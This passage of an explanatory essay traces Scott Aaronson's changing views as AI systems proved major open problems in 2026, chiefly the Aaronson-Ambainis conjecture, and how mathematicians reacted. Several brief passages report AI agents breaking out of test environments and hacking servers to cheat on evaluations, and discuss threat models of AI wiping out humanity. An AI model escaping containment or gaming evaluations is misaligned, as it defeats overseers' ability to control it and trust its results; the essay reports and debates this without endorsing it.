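f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃
```

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, for the same reason.

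The conjecture is strong because its bound does not depend on n. In a majority vote among a million and one bits, no bit has an influence above about 0.001, although the result varies as much as a coin toss. This is consistent with the conjecture only because a polynomial that computes the majority has a very high degree.

Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell had already proved a version of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in which the guaranteed influence shrinks exponentially with the degree, but the quantum application needs it to shrink only polynomially. In his post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalls that he even got the mathematician Terence Tao to spend an hour or two on the problem. He wrote the post in response to a 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, which they later withdrew.

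### From polynomials to a classical simulation

Beals and colleagues proved in 1998 that if a quantum algorithm queries its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. A classical computer can therefore simulate the algorithm by estimating the polynomial. It reads the most influential bit and substitutes its value, which leaves a polynomial in fewer bits. It repeats this until the polynomial is nearly constant. The value of the polynomial is then approximately the probability that the quantum algorithm answers "yes", and the computer has found it without reading the rest of the input.

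The conjecture guarantees that this doesn't take too long. The influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T at the start, and each reading reduces the expected total by the influence of the bit it reads, so the total soon runs out if every bit read has a substantial influence. Turturean (2026) shows in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ readings are enough to get within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of strings. For fixed ε and δ, doubling T multiplies this number by 256. The number is far too large to be practical, but it is polynomial in T, so an exponential advantage on most strings is impossible.

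The proof does not affect Shor's algorithm because it guarantees that the classical simulation works only on most strings. The key step of Shor's algorithm works on periodic strings, which are such a tiny fraction of all strings that the simulation may fail on every one of them. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson listed other speedups that the proof does not affect. Quantum simulations of physics and chemistry generally don't rely on black-box queries. The proof also doesn't apply to search problems, which ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. In 2022, Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem with an exponential quantum speedup even when the black box is random.

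Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, nevertheless told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only a kind of speedup that he and Ambainis had already conjectured to be impossible. He later added that Domingos had posted a partial correction, "or maybe not".

The proof also affects a question in complexity theory that Fortnow and Rogers asked in 1998, which is whether quantum computers can solve more yes-or-no problems than classical ones when both have access to a random black box. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that showing they can, even if the classical computer is allowed to fail on a small fraction of inputs, would now require proving a quantum advantage without a black box.

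### How the proof works

Turturean's theorem guarantees that some bit has an influence of at least about 0.0025 × ε^(5/2)/d⁶. This bound is very weak for small polynomials. In the four-bit example, where the variance is 0.0725, it guarantees an influence of about 0.00000006, while x₄ has an influence of 0.25. The theorem is valuable because its d⁶ replaces a term exponential in d.

The proof relies on certificates. For a yes-or-no function, a certificate is a set of bits whose values settle the answer, whatever the other bits are. If the rule is "yes if any bit is 1", a single 1 certifies a "yes", but certifying a "no" requires every bit. The proof uses a fractional version, which gives each bit a weight so that changing the input never alters p by more than the combined weight of the changed bits. Agarwal and Ben-David had shown that a total weight of around d² is always enough.

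The remaining step was to show that light certificates force some bit to be influential. The proof turns p into yes-or-no functions according to whether its value exceeds a threshold. Inputs where p is close to the threshold then need very heavy certificates, so a bound based on the heaviest one would be useless. The new inequality instead uses an average over the "yes" inputs and another over the "no" inputs, in which heavy certificates count for little. Blanc and colleagues say this averaging is the new part, since a worst-case version already followed from earlier work.

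Proving the inequality involves matching each "yes" input with another "yes" input that is as close as possible to its exact opposite. The number of mismatches at each bit must stay within a limit set by that bit's influence. An easy method is to flip the bits one at a time, skipping any flip that would turn the answer into a "no", but this fails when the certificates also require certain bits to flip. The proof instead adds up all possible matchings as a determinant, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. Many cancel, and any matching that survives can be repaired to flip the required bits without adding mismatches at any position. Blanc and colleagues call the signed sum "the magical step", and Turturean leaves open whether someone can construct the matching directly.

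### What the AI contributed to the proof

David Turturean of PSI chose the problem and built the harness, the software that coordinated many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. Turturean says that the copies searched for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised one another, and that AI produced all the mathematical statements in the paper. The copies had a complete proof on the third day, with an exponent of 22 in the conjecture's bound. When told to work on related open problems, the system improved the exponent to 11 and then to 7, which gave the final bound of (ε/d)⁷.

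Like GPT-5's function, the proof draws on earlier work. The model used a lemma that David Reimer had used to prove another conjecture in 2000, and the argument follows a plan that Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang published in 2023. But the plan depended on an inequality that was false, so the AI proof uses a new one instead. This makes the proof much harder to attribute to recall than GPT-5's function, which is standard in random matrix theory. Aaronson's estimates also suggest that the proof was harder to find. He had expected to need a week or two to solve his problem without GPT-5, while he thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture "with some more years".

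Aaronson could check GPT-5's suggestion himself, but when he announced the proof of the conjecture, he did not yet understand it. He said he believed it because Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, had accepted it, and because human experts had read and understood it. Blanc, Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case that August, wrote an exposition that reorganizes the argument into four main steps. They used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the proof and took no payment from Anthropic or PSI.

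It is unclear how much the harness contributed to the result. Aaronson wrote that he did not know, and Turturean's account of the run includes no comparison with the model working alone. The closest comparison is with the work of three researchers at Stony Brook University. In *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder disclose that they had spent four months on the problem with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6. They reached similar ideas but found no equivalent of the certificate inequality. This suggests that expert guidance and a public model were not enough, but the Stony Brook group differed from PSI in its model, methods and line of attack, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

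They needed only a special case of the inequality, and four days after Turturean posted his 60-page paper, they posted a proof a few pages long. For yes-or-no questions defined for only some strings, the proof lowers the bound on how fast the number of classical queries grows, from the eighth power of the number of quantum queries to the sixth.

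## How Aaronson's expectations of AI changed

By the time an AI proved the conjecture named after him, Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need his proofs. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), he wrote that if he ever proved another theorem, it would only be for enjoyment or edification. Three years earlier, he had been grading GPT-4's arithmetic. His own tests explain only part of this change. They showed how good the models were at the time, but he revised his forecasts about mathematicians and AI risk mostly because of results that other people obtained in 2026.

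### The old sceptical position

In the same post, Aaronson recalled that around 2006, he and many colleagues found it wildly implausible that a self-improving AI would emerge from a hacker's basement and take over the world without warning. They expected to see signs first, with AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. They thought that would be the time to panic. Aaronson wrote this after both signs had appeared, so his account may make their 2006 views sound clearer than they were.

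Aaronson's 2023 remarks, such as the joke about the chess-playing horse, were mostly about how far AI had already come. In September 2025, after GPT-5 had helped with his QMA proof, he thought AI could get an expert unstuck. But Willison also quotes his view that it "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper", at least if the paper has to be correct and good. He qualified this with "right now", and within eight months a model had produced a complete and correct argument for a famous open problem. People still disagree about whether AI writes good papers.

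### May to September 2026

The problem was Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n and is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. An internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by finding arrangements with about n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number of around 10⁻³⁸. This ε is so small that n would need some 3 × 10³⁷ digits before the extra factor, n^ε, reached 2. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

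In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (May 2026), Aaronson listed reasons not to read too much into the model's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. The public hears less about the hundreds of problems on which the model failed. Mathematicians had spent most of their effort trying to prove Erdős right, and few specialists in the area knew the algebraic number theory needed for the counterexample. Perhaps AI was picking "medium-hanging fruits" that people had missed by accident. Aaronson still expected progress to keep accelerating. He didn't know whether to hope or dread that it would reach P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If it did, he thought, mathematicians would at most choose the questions and try to understand the answers.

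Some of his readers replied that Erdős's problems had never been serious mathematics, unlike algebraic geometry or the building of grand theories. Aaronson told them to compare AI with what it had been four years earlier and expect progress to continue at least as fast. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is a better answer because nobody disputes that it is serious mathematics. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's models to prove a generalized version. But the hypothesis is a precisely stated question, so the proof is weaker evidence of whether AI can build theories.

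In August, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in those fields in the style he had known. He doubted it was literally humanity's last year.

Two other results in that post concerned questions Aaronson had posed himself, though he ran neither project. Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung announced a proof of a conjecture that he and Alex Arkhipov had made 16 years earlier, and acknowledged discussing ideas with ChatGPT. Another group came closer to settling his 2016 question about shadow tomography, the task of predicting the results of many measurements of an unknown quantum state from a few copies of it. They credited the main ideas to ChatGPT.

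The second warning sign had also appeared, with AI agents breaking out of test environments and hacking into servers. Aaronson found it somewhat comforting that they did this to cheat on evaluations and not to pursue strange goals of their own.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents found that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". A smooth flow can develop a singularity in a finite time, in this case when a smooth outside force acts on it. The approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster gave conflicting accounts of who had contributed what.

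A week later Aaronson wrote that the singularity, the point at which AI progress moves beyond human control or prediction, "has already started", though very unevenly. He reasoned that if someone had sent the recent news back 20 years, he would have recognized it as the beginning of the singularity. He also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong.

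This concession is narrower than it sounds. Aaronson agreed with Yudkowsky about which problem mattered most, but in the same post he wrote that there was still enormous uncertainty about how things would go. His argument is also mainly about consistency. It works against anyone who accepted the old list of warning signs and now wants a new one, but the list never specified what would happen after the signs appeared.

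### October and November 2026

That autumn Aaronson was giving a talk called "Are We Cooked?", which he had to update each time with the theorems AI had proved since the last one. He recorded one version on 2 October, a date he described as "ancient times" when he posted the recording in mid-November.

Four days after the recording, OpenAI released 372 results at once. The one Aaronson put first in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around as on a clock. It says that even when some solution is guaranteed to satisfy 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It implies that for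 many practical problems, the best known approximate methods are about as good as fast methods can get. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumors of the proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

The release also answered Aaronson's worry in May about unreported failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI's model tried at about 4,000, so the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, and 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research mathematics.

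A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson found this position untenable. He thought that the group gave no reason why holding back would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers, that anyone is entitled to try an open problem, and that no one could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers had the same tools. He wanted mathematicians to pressure AI companies instead about the pace of AI progress, alignment and preventing catastrophe.

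Later in October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about the hardness of a standard puzzle called 3SAT. In 3SAT you look for true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and the hypothesis was that this takes time exponential in the number n of unknowns. The new algorithm needs about exp(n/√log n) steps, which is still too slow to be practical for large n. After this result, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent.

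He raised it to 96 after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as he explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and it concerns the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger matrices follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. Although the permanent looks simpler, nobody knows a fast way to compute it. The result that had excited Aaronson most in August was a lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications it requires. By late November, Anthropic had a far stronger one:

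```
August:    at least about  n² × log log n
November:  at least about  n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)),  for some constant c > 0
```

An n × n matrix has n² entries, so the August bound is only slightly more than the work of using each entry once. The exponent in the November bound grows slowly with n, so the bound eventually exceeds n³, n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of n, as VP ≠ VNP requires. OpenAI released a proof with a slightly weaker bound on the same day.

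The one-point rise was in Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP is true, which he had hardly doubted before. The bigger change was in how soon he expected a proof. On 24 November he said he had no idea whether one would come the next day or in a year. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that it was "not far".

In between, OpenAI had proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps. The school method takes about n³, and many of Aaronson's colleagues had been confident that the true exponent was 2. Aaronson had never expected proving that it exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, so the result removed a reason he had for thinking P ≠ NP was out of reach.

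His standard for believing a proof changed too. In 2025 he had checked GPT-5's suggestions himself. Later he assumed that a proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise. His evidence was that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

He went further in *Now It Can Be Told* (30 November 2026). He knew only the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper and what he had heard about it. He assumed that its quantum attack worked and concluded that some of the main forms of "post-quantum" encryption were not secure against quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses they had found did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. This is hard to reconcile with Aaronson's conclusion, unless the statement is about different work.

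### Can people keep up with the proofs?

Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at Austin, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. In messages Aaronson published, she said OpenAI's paper was impossible to read without AI help and its citations were often irrelevant. She then studied it with Khot, other leading experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About four weeks after the release, she gave a three-hour lecture on the proof's structure and the new code at its center. She did not get to the soundness analysis, which has to show that the construction never makes an unsolvable system look solvable.

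The physicist Matt Strassler took a harsher view in an October essay collected on Planet Musings (2026). He accepted that AI was transforming mathematics and theoretical physics but called most of OpenAI's papers "pretty useless", even if correct, because there are too few experts to check them and make them usable. He feared that tens of thousands of such papers a month would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt.

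Terence Tao had described a similar danger on 3 September, five days before the Navier-Stokes announcement. *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), by eChai, summarizes his posts as saying that a company could run the whole search in private with enormous computing power, technically solve the problem, and add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI's October release gave this worry some support because, according to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the 372 results came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried.

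Aaronson largely agrees with Strassler about how hard the proofs are to digest. He expected mathematicians to need years to digest the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. But he differs from Strassler over what a proof is worth before it has been digested, and compared the many new results to Galileo's first look at the stars through a telescope. Proofs also vary widely in how long they take to digest. The Stony Brook group shortened the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture within days, though the group had a head start.

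### Who chooses the questions?

In May, Aaronson had suggested that choosing questions might be the work left for mathematicians. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, considers it central to the job. In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (December 2026), Braverman argues that most theorems have no practical use and matter because people decide that they do. AI can help explore and evaluate questions, he writes, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He compares proofs to gold, which would quickly lose its value if someone invented alchemy, and says nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards.

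Aaronson had accused AI sceptics of moving the goalposts, but he meant that they had predicted AI would not do something and then, when it did, denied that it counted. Braverman wants mathematicians to change what they reward, which they can do while admitting that the prediction was wrong.

I think Braverman is right about who decides, but this doesn't settle how much work will be left for mathematicians. AI may come to suggest questions that they prefer to their own, and they could then end up doing little more than approving them. Braverman answers that a community can judge what matters only if plenty of its members are still doing mathematics. He also argues that society will need mathematically trained people to stay in charge of the machines.

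### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Aaronson's confidence in AI proofs comes largely from Lean, and most other kinds of work have no equivalent. Strassler points out that in physics, an AI might invent seven new theories of quantum gravity, but only experiments could show which of them, if any, describes our universe. The agents' hacking is evidence of ability outside mathematics, but success is also easy to recognize there, since it is clear whether an agent got into the server.

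In late November, Aaronson hoped that the singularity would "merely" be one for people who work on hard math problems. A few days earlier, he had mentioned that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months, but he gave no date of his own.

In an essay on Planet Musings, another mathematician separates three steps that Aaronson combines when he discusses warning signs. For AI to wipe out humanity, it must have wants that nobody intended, those wants must lead it to kill people, and it must be able to do so. After the summer's hacking incidents, the mathematician considers the first step practically certain. He gives the second a medium probability and is most unsure about the third, so he declines to estimate the overall probability.
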